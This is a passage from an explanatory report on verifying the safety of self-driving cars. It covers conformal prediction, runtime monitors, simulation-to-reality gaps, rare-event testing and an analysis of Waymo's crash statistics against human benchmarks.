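A verifier can use the tube in place of all the positions the pedestrian could physically reach. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for collision avoidance, the verifier adds the tube's radius to the required gap. If the radius is 0.8 meters and the car must stay 1 meter away from the pedestrian, it plans to stay 1.8 meters away from the predicted position.

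After three seconds, a person who walks at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 6 meters of the starting point. A tube with a radius of 0.8 meters covers much less space, so the car can turn much sooner, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The induction argument for fallback maneuvers holds only if each region contains the pedestrian until the fallback ends, and a tube sometimes doesn't.

Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to the controlled system's own motion, and their simulated tests include lane following. A network predicts the state at each future step, conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction, and a verifier checks that none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state. The chance that the true state falls outside its set adds up over the steps, so a 90 percent guarantee over 50 steps can require 99.8 percent at each step.

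The final bound also accounts for the limited number of starting states checked. With the paper's settings, the bound could not exceed about 83 percent even if all 2,000 test runs passed. The theorem also assumes that the coverage holds from each starting state separately, which is a stronger guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction provides.

### Traffic that reacts to the car

A car's own behavior can break the exchangeability condition. Suppose a developer calibrates the predictions on left turns in which the car waited behind the line, then deploys a policy that creeps forward. Oncoming drivers may brake in response, or speed up to close the gap, so the prediction errors recorded during calibration may no longer be representative.

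Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches, using a predictor that ignored this reaction. Calibrating only once gave coverage close to zero, against a target of 90 percent, because the calibrated radius was about 0.54 and the pedestrian's reaction required about 0.78. Recalibrating after each change of plan also failed at first, because the data always came from the previous plan.

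Their remedy adds a margin for the reaction. After 1,000 runs with the current plan, the method computes the radius q and then uses

new radius = q + β × (change in the plan),

where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's controls. Coverage then stayed at the target while the car's plan improved. The guarantee requires a valid β and a first radius that is already large enough. For real pedestrians, someone would have to estimate both from data, and an unusually nervous person could exceed them.

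Binny and Dixit instead repeat the calibration until the behavior of the car and other road users settles, which they prove will happen if each side reacts weakly enough to changes in the other. *When Environments Shift* (2026) enlarges the regions to allow for differences between calibration and deployment. All these methods replace the assumption that nothing changes with a limit on how much can change.

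### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the car makes an unnecessary intervention about every 2.8 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars makes one about every ten seconds. At the setting that catches 95 percent of misses, TRIM's false-alarm rate per frame is about 76 percent, or 76,000 times as high.

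Unnecessary interventions by a monitor can cause crashes. Suppose that a perception failure would cause one crash every 1,000 hours, and that the monitor always catches it but also makes 360 unnecessary hard stops in the same period. The monitor prevents more crashes than it causes only if fewer than one in 360 of those stops leads to a crash. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends judging monitors by missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the consequences of intervening, as well as accuracy.

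Requiring two alarms in a row does not remove most false alarms, because successive frames show almost the same scene and whatever caused the first alarm usually causes the second. If false alarms were independent, this requirement would reduce a rate of one in 1,000 checks to one in a million. A milder response, such as slowing down, reduces the harm from each false alarm, though it may not be enough when the alarm is real.

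### How late an alarm can come

A monitor must trigger before the car has used up its safety margin, and Zheng and colleagues note that this margin must cover delays in sensing, computing and braking. In the earlier left-turn example, the car travels at 10 m/s and is 8 meters from the conflict area at the second check. Suppose the perception software misses an oncoming car at that moment, so the verifier approves the turn. Stopping takes 6.25 meters, which leaves 1.75 meters, or 0.175 seconds, for the monitor to raise an alarm and the brakes to engage. After that, the car can no longer stop before the conflict area, and completing the turn may be safer than braking.

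The last stage of TRIM takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so computing speed is not the main obstacle. But the frames in its test were half a second apart, so an alarm that depended on the next frame would come too late for this turn. A version that predicts misses 1.5 seconds ahead was almost as accurate as one that detects them in the current frame, possibly because many misses last that long. It would give the car enough time to stop, but false alarms would be about as frequent.

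The proof in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) requires the alarm to come no later than the first perception fault, defined as an error larger than a stated bound. At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that uses no learned perception. Both plans start with the same action, so the vehicle can still follow the fallback if the alarm comes at the next step.

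This also changes normal driving. In one of their simulations, a drone has to cross a busy road and land if its vision fails. It slows down, and starts to cross only once it has a plan for landing on the far side. A car could similarly brake along a path it had already verified, relying on its wheel-speed and motion sensors. It would have to approach the corner slowly enough for that path to end before the oncoming lane.

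Sinha and colleagues also use conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. If a fault occurs, the probability that the monitor misses it is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1) + shift,

where δ is a chosen risk, m is the number of recorded runs with a fault, and "shift" measures how much faults on the road differ from the recorded ones. To keep the total below one in 1,000, a developer needs at least 1,000 recorded faults even without any shift. With fewer, the only monitor that meets the limit is one that always raises an alarm. Nobody can put a tight limit on the shift without further assumptions, so the bound offers little protection against a kind of fault that never occurred in the recordings.

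## Testing in simulation and carrying the result over to real traffic

Safety layers and monitors miss some failures, so developers also search for failures before a car reaches the road. They do most of this in simulation, where a crash harms nobody. Waymo reviews millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles.

A simulated crash often exposes a real flaw in the policy. A low simulated crash rate is harder to interpret, because simulated traffic always differs somewhat from real traffic (the simulation gap). Even a small gap can cause the simulation to miss most of the crashes that would happen on the road.

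### What a simulator has to reproduce

A simulation first needs to reproduce the sensor data. Many simulators instead give the policy exact positions, which removes every perception error from the test. Others produce camera images and laser scans, but a simulated image that looks right to a person can still affect a network differently from a real image. In the fog tests described earlier, changing the fog's strength alone pushed a network's steering error past its tolerance.

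The simulator also needs a model of how the vehicle moves, including steering delay, tire grip and passenger weight. Errors in this model can make a simulated score almost worthless. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a four-legged robot, whose walking policy was trained in simulation, kept to a commanded speed in 200 real runs and in matching simulated ones. The correlation was 0.07, so the simulated results were almost no help in predicting the real ones.

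Other road users are even harder to simulate, because they react to the car and to one another. Situations must also occur as often in the simulator as they do in real traffic. A simulator could reproduce every left turn perfectly and still give the wrong crash rate if a child is hidden behind a van on one simulated turn in 10,000 but on one real turn in 1,000.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

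The easiest way to simulate other road users is to replay a recording of real traffic. They then move exactly as they did in the recording, whatever the ego vehicle does.

Replaying recorded traffic can produce a false collision at the left turn. In one recording, an oncoming car is 40 meters from the conflict area and travels at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). The car at the corner originally waited, so the oncoming driver never slowed down. The tested policy turns instead and needs 3.5 seconds to clear the area. The replayed car arrives after 3.2 seconds and drives into it. A real driver who responded after one second and then braked gently, at 2 m/s², would have covered only 37.5 meters when the ego vehicle cleared the area. The turn is still bad because it forces a driver with priority to brake, but it would not have caused a crash.

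Replay can also hide a real collision. In another recording, the original car edged into the intersection, and the oncoming driver slowed to 5 m/s to let it through. The tested policy instead waits behind the line and then turns abruptly. The replayed car still slows down, even though no car is edging out, and takes eight seconds to cover the last 40 meters. On the street, the driver would have had no reason to slow down, and the same turn could have ended in a crash.

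Luo and colleagues ran the same scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded city driving, with replayed and with reactive traffic to measure how much the choice matters. They checked how often the time to collision fell below one second. Time to collision is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current course and speed. At intersections, the correlation between the two results was only about 0.43, so the replay result accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the reactive result.

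Reactive traffic removes these errors but makes the result depend on a model of how people drive. If every simulated driver immediately notices the ego vehicle and brakes for it, a policy that cuts in front of people will look safe. The self-play policies described earlier collided at very different rates when driving among copies of themselves and among other cars, although both kinds of traffic were reactive.

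### Measuring the realism of simulated drivers

The standard test of simulated road users is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A simulator receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The evaluator then checks how probable the real continuation is, judging by the simulated ones. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists three groups of measurements: how road users move, how close they come to one another, and whether they stay on the road. A weighted average gives a score from 0 to 1. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because people in the same situation do different things and the recording contains only one outcome.

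SUMO, a widely used simulator with rule-based drivers, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version. Cornelisse and colleagues scored 0.68 with pure self-play, 0.725 after adding a little human driving data, and 0.755 with SMART, a network trained on 52 days of human driving. Scores from different years are only roughly comparable because the organizers change the measurements and weights every year, as *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains.

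A high realism score doesn't make a simulator suitable for safety tests. In the comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART had the best realism score but a worse collision rate than their self-play drivers with human data. The score mostly reflects ordinary driving because that is most of what the recordings contain, and running red lights has a weight of only 0.05 in the 2025 version. If real drivers fail to yield once in 10,000 turns, a simulated driver who fails to yield ten times as often would barely lower the score, but the crash rate at the left turn could be ten times too high.

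The challenge also scores only selected road users, mainly those that stay in view long enough. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds the rates at which all moving road users collide, leave the road or run red lights. These checks are closer to what a safety test needs, although eight-second scenes contain few of the events that cause crashes. A tester may also want to make simulated drivers faster or less careful. Lu, Zhu and Wang built drivers that can be adjusted in this way in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (2026). They note that the imitation models ranked above theirs for realism cannot.

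### Why a simulated crash rate does not carry over

Let P be the distribution of real drives and Q the distribution of simulated ones. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. A crash is one such event, so

real crash rate ≤ simulated crash rate + TV(P, Q).

If the policy crashes once in 10 million simulated miles and the distance between simulated and real traffic is 0.001 per mile, the real crash rate is at most 0.0000001 + 0.001 per mile, or about one crash in 1,000 miles. This upper bound is about 10,000 times the simulated rate.

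The bound is pessimistic, but no tighter bound follows from the two numbers alone. If some event occurs on one real mile in 1,000 and never in the simulator, the distance is at least 0.001. A car that crashed at every such event would have a crash rate close to the bound.

Small differences between simulated and real traffic also add up over a drive. At 30 miles per hour, a mile takes two minutes, or 1,200 steps at ten steps a second. If simulated traffic departs from real traffic with a probability of one in a million at each step, the statistical distance between the two can reach 0.0012 over a mile.

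The bound is useful only if the distance between simulated and real traffic is about as small as the crash rate itself. But showing with 95 percent confidence that no event missing from the simulator occurs more than once in 10 million miles takes about 30 million miles of real driving. A fleet that drove those miles without a crash would show, without a simulator, that its crash rate is below one per 10 million miles.

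A weaker condition is enough if only the crash rate matters. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) assume that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α. From a finite number of simulated runs, they derive an upper limit on the real failure probability at a chosen confidence level. With no failures in 30 million simulated miles, for example, the limit at 95 percent confidence is one in 10 million per mile, plus α. They acknowledge that α may be hard to specify. For crashes, α is a limit on how much the simulator understates the real crash rate, so justifying a tight value requires already knowing most of what the test is meant to find out.

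Vincent and colleagues also correct for picking the best of several test results, which is easy to overlook even with a perfect simulator. A developer who tests 20 versions of a policy and keeps the one with the best result has partly selected for luck. If each version's limit holds with 95 percent confidence, confidence in the chosen version's limit may be only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Restoring it to 95 percent requires a limit with 99.74 percent confidence for each version, which takes about twice as many crash-free miles per version.

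Researchers can sometimes directly measure the gap between simulated and real vehicle motion. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds, for every state and action, how far the expected next state can differ between a model and the system it represents. The bound holds with a stated confidence and requires a limit on how quickly the difference can change between nearby states. Such a limit is plausible for steering and braking, but much less so for a pedestrian, who may step off the curb in one scene and stay put in an almost identical one.

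### What paired tests can estimate

A developer who has both real and simulated results for the same situations can correct the simulator's average. Luo and colleagues take n paired drives, with a real result F and a simulated result G for each, and add k drives that exist only in simulation. Their estimate of the real average is

average of (F − βG) over the pairs + β × average of G over the extra simulated drives.

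With β = 1, the estimate is the simulated average plus the typical difference between real and simulated results. If the closest gap to another vehicle averages 10 meters in the extra simulated drives, and real gaps in the pairs are half a meter smaller than simulated ones, the estimate is 9.5 meters. An inaccurate simulator can therefore still be useful, as long as its errors are consistent.

The method uses the β that minimizes the variance of the estimate. This reduces the variance by a fraction ρ² × k/(k + n), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results.

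Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, tried this with a real self-driving car and a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. They used 138 real drives through intersections, each paired with a simulated version, and 781 additional simulated drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83 percent. Without the simulator, the same precision would have required 807 real drives.

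This is good evidence that a simulator can reduce the road testing needed to measure some quantities. The correlation was probably so high because the simulator reconstructed scenes the car had driven through and ran the same policy in them. If a new policy takes a different path, the simulation can be wrong in more ways.

Crashes are rare, so the 138 real drives may include none. F is then zero every time, and the pairs cannot show whether simulated crashes predict real ones. The 138 drives alone would then show only that the crash rate is below about 2 percent per drive. Luo and colleagues state that their method covers average performance and may not capture safety-critical cases. The method also assumes that the drives are a random sample of real traffic, but developers often collect the interesting ones.

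Companies have begun to advertise paired tests. The self-driving company Waabi reports a 99.7 percent "realism score" for how closely its vehicle's driving in simulation matches its real-world driving, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waymo says internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date for its own simulator, but other companies don't share measurements like Waabi's. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on it. That requirement is sensible, but a 99.7 percent score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic for crashes, since every crash could fall within the remaining 0.3 percent.

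### Searching for rare failures

Even with a perfect simulator, ordinary driving is a slow way to find crashes. If a policy crashes on average once in 10 million miles, estimating its crash rate to within about 10 percent takes about 100 crashes, or about a billion simulated miles.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make the car crash. The adversary controls the car's surroundings, such as other drivers' acceleration and sensor errors. It receives a large reward for a crash and a penalty for each improbable action, usually based on the logarithm of the action's probability. If a run ends without a crash, it is also penalized for how far the car was from one. Its best strategy is therefore the most probable way to make the car crash.

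At the left turn, one crash might happen only if an oncoming driver ignores the ego vehicle, which has a probability of one in 1,000. Another might happen only if a pedestrian turns back halfway (one in 100) and a sensor loses her at that moment (one in 1,000). The second combination has a probability of one in 100,000, so the adversary should select the first crash. An engineer can then study that crash and fix its cause.

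The adversarial search doesn't give a crash rate. Ten thousand different crashes, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to a 1 percent risk, even though none looks alarming alone. Failing to find a crash also doesn't prove that none exists, because the adversary may have learned badly.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that the time to collision falls below a safe threshold in normal traffic, instead of trying to prove the policy correct. It argues that nobody can fully define correct driving, since a car may, for example, have to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

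Importance sampling makes such estimates affordable. The tester makes dangerous events more frequent, then gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of a drive x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, then

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the drives that end in a crash,

where n is the number of drives sampled from q.

Take an oncoming driver who fails to notice the ego vehicle on one turn in 10,000, and a policy that crashes in half of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 20,000 turns, so 1,000 ordinary simulated turns would probably contain none. The tester instead makes the driver inattentive on half of the turns:

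1. About 500 of the 1,000 turns have an inattentive driver, and about 250 end in a crash.
2. Each of these crashes has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 0.0002.
3. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, or one crash in 20,000 turns.

The estimate has a typical error of about 5 percent. Ordinary simulation would need 6.7 million turns for the same precision.

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same correction to convert results from deliberately aggressive traffic into a crash rate for normal traffic. The correction relies on p, which comes from a model of human drivers. If drivers overlook the ego vehicle once in 10,000 turns in the model but once in 1,000 in real traffic, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

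The tester can also make the wrong events more frequent. Testers usually choose q by using a simple stand-in for the tested car to predict which events will be dangerous. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, warn that this may underestimate the crash rate if the tested car has weaknesses that the stand-in lacks. In the example, the policy might also crash on one turn in 10,000 with an attentive driver, which would triple the true rate. A test of 1,000 turns would include such a crash only about one time in 20, so the estimate would usually stay at one in 20,000. If the test did include one, the crash's weight of about 2 would raise the estimate about fortyfold. Yang and colleagues reduce the problem by using several stand-ins and adjusting the mix as results come in.

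### Simulated bad drivers at the University of Michigan

The best-known use of these ideas is a 2023 *Nature* study by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how they put a real self-driving car on two test tracks, one urban and one highway, and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. A neural network controlled when the virtual drivers did something dangerous.

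Training such a network is difficult because almost every moment of a drive is irrelevant to crashes. Their method, dense deep reinforcement learning, removes these moments and joins the critical ones, so the network learns only from situations where a driver's choice could matter. According to Michigan Engineering, this reduced the test miles required by 99.99 percent, a factor of 10,000.

The reduction makes the test more statistically efficient but doesn't make the simulated drivers more realistic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group models human drivers in a later version of the test. The simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard rule for changing lanes. Neither produces realistic crashes, so each driver also has a small probability of overlooking other vehicles,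 traffic lights or signs for a while. The team adjusted these probabilities to match five years of crash data from Michigan. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the data.

The close match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because the team tuned the model to the same data. Many models of inattention could give the same total. Two models might predict the same crash rate among human drivers but different reactions to a robotaxi that hesitates halfway through a left turn, so the test result would depend on which model the team chose.

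During the test, the program identifies the virtual vehicle most likely to cause a crash. It multiplies the probability of that vehicle's dangerous maneuvers by 3,000, capping the result at 10 percent at intersections and 1 percent elsewhere. At an intersection, for example, a maneuver's probability rises from one in 100,000 to 3 percent, and a resulting crash gets a weight of 1/3,000.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban course. They estimated about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed faults that nobody had thought to look for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck. The team reported the fault and the developers fixed it.

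However, at one crash every 330 miles, ordinary simulation would also have found the problem quickly. The method is most valuable for a car that crashes once in millions of miles, but it is also hardest to check for such a car because there are few real crashes to compare against. The estimate also leaves out perception, since Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all road users. They did the same on the test track, where a real car running Autoware had similar kinds of crashes, but they report no crash rate from the track. They name sensor data and human behavior as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

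The team also ran Autoware through 14 set scenarios, and it passed six. It passed all 53 versions of a left turn across oncoming traffic and all 50 versions with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian crossed elsewhere, it failed 26 of 33. The other road users in these scenarios follow a fixed course, so the left-turn tests show that Autoware can yield, but not how it copes with a driver who hesitates.

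### Generated streets and closed-loop training

Newer simulators generate the sensor data as well. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive 3D scenes. The Waymo model produces camera images and matching laser scans, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or other road users, partly by typing a request. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the sensor data a Waymo car would have recorded there.

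When the car leaves the recorded path, a generative model can fill in areas the original cameras didn't record, whereas a reconstructed scene has gaps there. This is the generative model's main advantage. At the left turn, the recording doesn't show the sidewalk behind the van, so the simulator has to generate it if the tested policy creeps forward. That sidewalk could plausibly be empty or have a child waiting on it, and the recording doesn't determine how often each should appear.

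A simulated encounter with an elephant can show whether the car stops for one, but it can't help estimate a crash rate unless someone knows how often cars encounter elephants. The realism of the generated scenes is also hard to check. Waymo took Genie 3, which learned from ordinary video, and trained it further to produce laser scans, but there may be no real scan of a tornado to compare with a generated one. Waymo's announcement calls the simulations hyper-realistic but gives no measurements.

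Developers also train policies in simulators of this kind. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents AlpaGym, an open platform for reinforcement learning in which a learned traffic model reacts to the car. AlpaGym runs on AlpaSim, a simulator that NVIDIA also uses for testing and for a public challenge. The challenge measures how long a policy drives before it causes an incident.

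Scores from recordings and from closed-loop simulation can rank policies differently. In NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), two versions of its Alpamayo driving model deviate from the recorded human path by almost the same distance, 0.916 and 0.911 meters. In the AlpaSim simulator, they score 1.37 and 1.50, but the difference could be chance, given uncertainties of 0.10 and 0.13. An older version deviates by 1.22 meters, a third more, but scores 0.73, about half as much. The closed-loop score is more relevant to safety because it includes the consequences of the car's own mistakes, but neither score measures how the policy drives on real roads.

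Testing a policy in the same simulator it was trained in can also hide unsafe behavior. If the simulated drivers always brake when a car noses into their lane, the policy will learn to nose in through reinforcement learning, and the test will count this as safe even though real drivers may not brake. Testing the policy with a traffic model not used in its training would expose some of these unsafe behaviors.

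### One base model for driver, simulator and critic

The same concern applies to the large networks behind these systems. Waymo uses one base model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to build its driving policy, its simulator and its Critic, a program that looks for bad driving. Nvidia offers its Alpamayo models for both training and grading smaller driving networks.

Building the simulator, the policy and the Critic on the same base model saves work and lets them all benefit from the same data, but they may also share its errors. If the base model has learned little about people who use wheelchairs, the simulator may rarely generate them, the policy may respond badly to them, and the Critic may not detect either problem.

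The rate of undetected mistakes depends on how much the policy's errors overlap with the Critic's. If the policy makes a serious mistake in one scene in 1,000 and the Critic independently misses one mistake in 100, one scene in 100,000 contains an undetected mistake. If shared blind spots make the Critic miss half of the mistakes, the rate is one in 2,000, which is 50 times as high.

Waymo responds that it keeps the roles apart. It says the Critic stops the driving policy from "grading its own homework", and human engineers review the most complex cases. A separate validation layer in the car also checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. These measures should catch many errors, especially where a check relies on simple physics. But the validation layer is also based on AI, and training two programs separately doesn't make them independent if they start from the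 same model.

Real driving is the more independent check, because the base model doesn't generate what happens on the street. A developer could count the real collisions and near misses that the simulator had never produced and the Critic had failed to flag. Waymo says there is no substitute for driverless miles, which reveal situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over".

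## Counting crashes and failures on real roads

Counting crashes on public roads avoids the simulation gap, because the other drivers and pedestrians are real. Waymo has driven enough miles without a human at the wheel to show that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same cities. But its cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions from either fault, so neither showed up in its crash statistics.

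### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash on every mile, independently of all other miles. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n miles without a death, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

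p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, after n miles without an event such as a death, the event's true rate is below 3/n per mile with 95 percent confidence. If the rate were higher, a run of n miles without the event would have had less than a 5 percent chance.

About 1.2 people die on US roads per 100 million miles driven. To show that a driverless car is at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organization RAND, makes this argument but arrives at 275 million miles because it uses the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time of the study, the Google project that became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles.

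If one death occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles the fleet must drive 395 million miles instead of 250 million. Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles for cars as safe as human drivers. Safer cars would have to drive more miles, since deaths would be rarer. Injuries are common enough that showing parity with human drivers is manageable. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, it would take about 4 million miles without an injury.

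These calculations assume that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher objects that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in it beforehand, and prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

Suppose engineers believe that a car's death rate is either half or twice the human rate, so 0.6 or 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles. If they initially consider both equally likely, 100 million miles without a death reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 14 percent. If earlier evidence had already reduced it to 10 percent, the same miles reduce it to 2 percent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on evidence gathered before the car went on the road, and the post warns that strong claims remain hard to prove.

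### Waymo's crash record

On its safety data hub, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The total consists of 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark for the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes.

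If 55 fewer crashes are a reduction of 94.82 percent, the benchmark predicts 58 crashes and Waymo had three. The same calculation gives the counts for the other main outcomes.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
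| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals treat the benchmark as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's counts. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

Some of the largest reductions were in the crashes most relevant to an unprotected left turn. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The smallest reduction was in rear-end crashes, which numbered 88, compared with 169 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include any in which another driver rear-ended a Waymo car.

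The hub gives no separate figure for deaths because Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. By the rule of three, 271 million miles without a death would be barely enough to show that the death rate is no higher than the national rate.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* lists the main results, including 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. The reduction in serious crashes has persisted as the fleet has grown, and Waymo (2026) put it at 94 percent after 220 million miles.

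### Choosing the human benchmark

The percentages depend as much on the expected counts as on the observed ones. Waymo calculates the expected counts from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if the benchmark counted crashes.

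Waymo also adjusts for unreported crashes. It has to report every crash with an alleged injury, but about 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate by nearly half. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

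One objection is that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo responds that its comparison is meant to measure the effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. It also cites a study it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent lower than for recent models. The second figure addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are newer, but it doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver.

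Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so they have fewer people inside to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for injury crashes in general, but the three serious crashes are too few to test whether it holds for serious crashes too.

Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark can't account for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow.

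### The company as its own source

Waymo counts the miles, calculates the benchmark and decides which results to display. In June 2025, for example, it changed the hub to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025), which is reasonable because serious injuries matter more than minor vehicle damage.

Waymo has limited room to distort the results because federal rules require it to report its crashes, the regulator publishes the reports, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's June announcement that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

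The count of serious injuries is the most sensitive to missing reports. Waymo includes a crash in this count only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks the severity as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. There are so few cases that two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent, though that would still be a large reduction.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and kept the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The crash rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower,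 close to Waymo's own figure.

The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. On Waymo's hub, injury crashes in San Francisco are 90 percent below the benchmark. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because the IIHS count includes crashes that only damaged property, but they show how much the result can depend on which crashes are counted.

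IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The researchers found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, ten involving Zoox and ten involving all other operators, but these counts can't be fairly compared without knowing how far each company's cars drove. The lack of mileage data also prevents a fair comparison with Tesla's robotaxis. Crash figures for the driver-assistance system in Tesla's ordinary cars can't fill the gap, because a human has to supervise that system and can prevent some crashes.

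### Software that changes during the count

Every version of Waymo's driverless software contributed to the 271 million miles, so the crash rate is an average over many policies. Waymo argues that the average mostly reflects recent versions because most of the miles are recent, and that smaller samples would be less conclusive. It relies on a separate safety review to approve each new release.

Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a new software version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse, which would take less than four weeks. The 250 million miles needed to show the same for deaths would take more than a year, and Waymo would have replaced the software long before then.

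A new version can also introduce a fault that rarely leads to a crash. This happened in August 2025.

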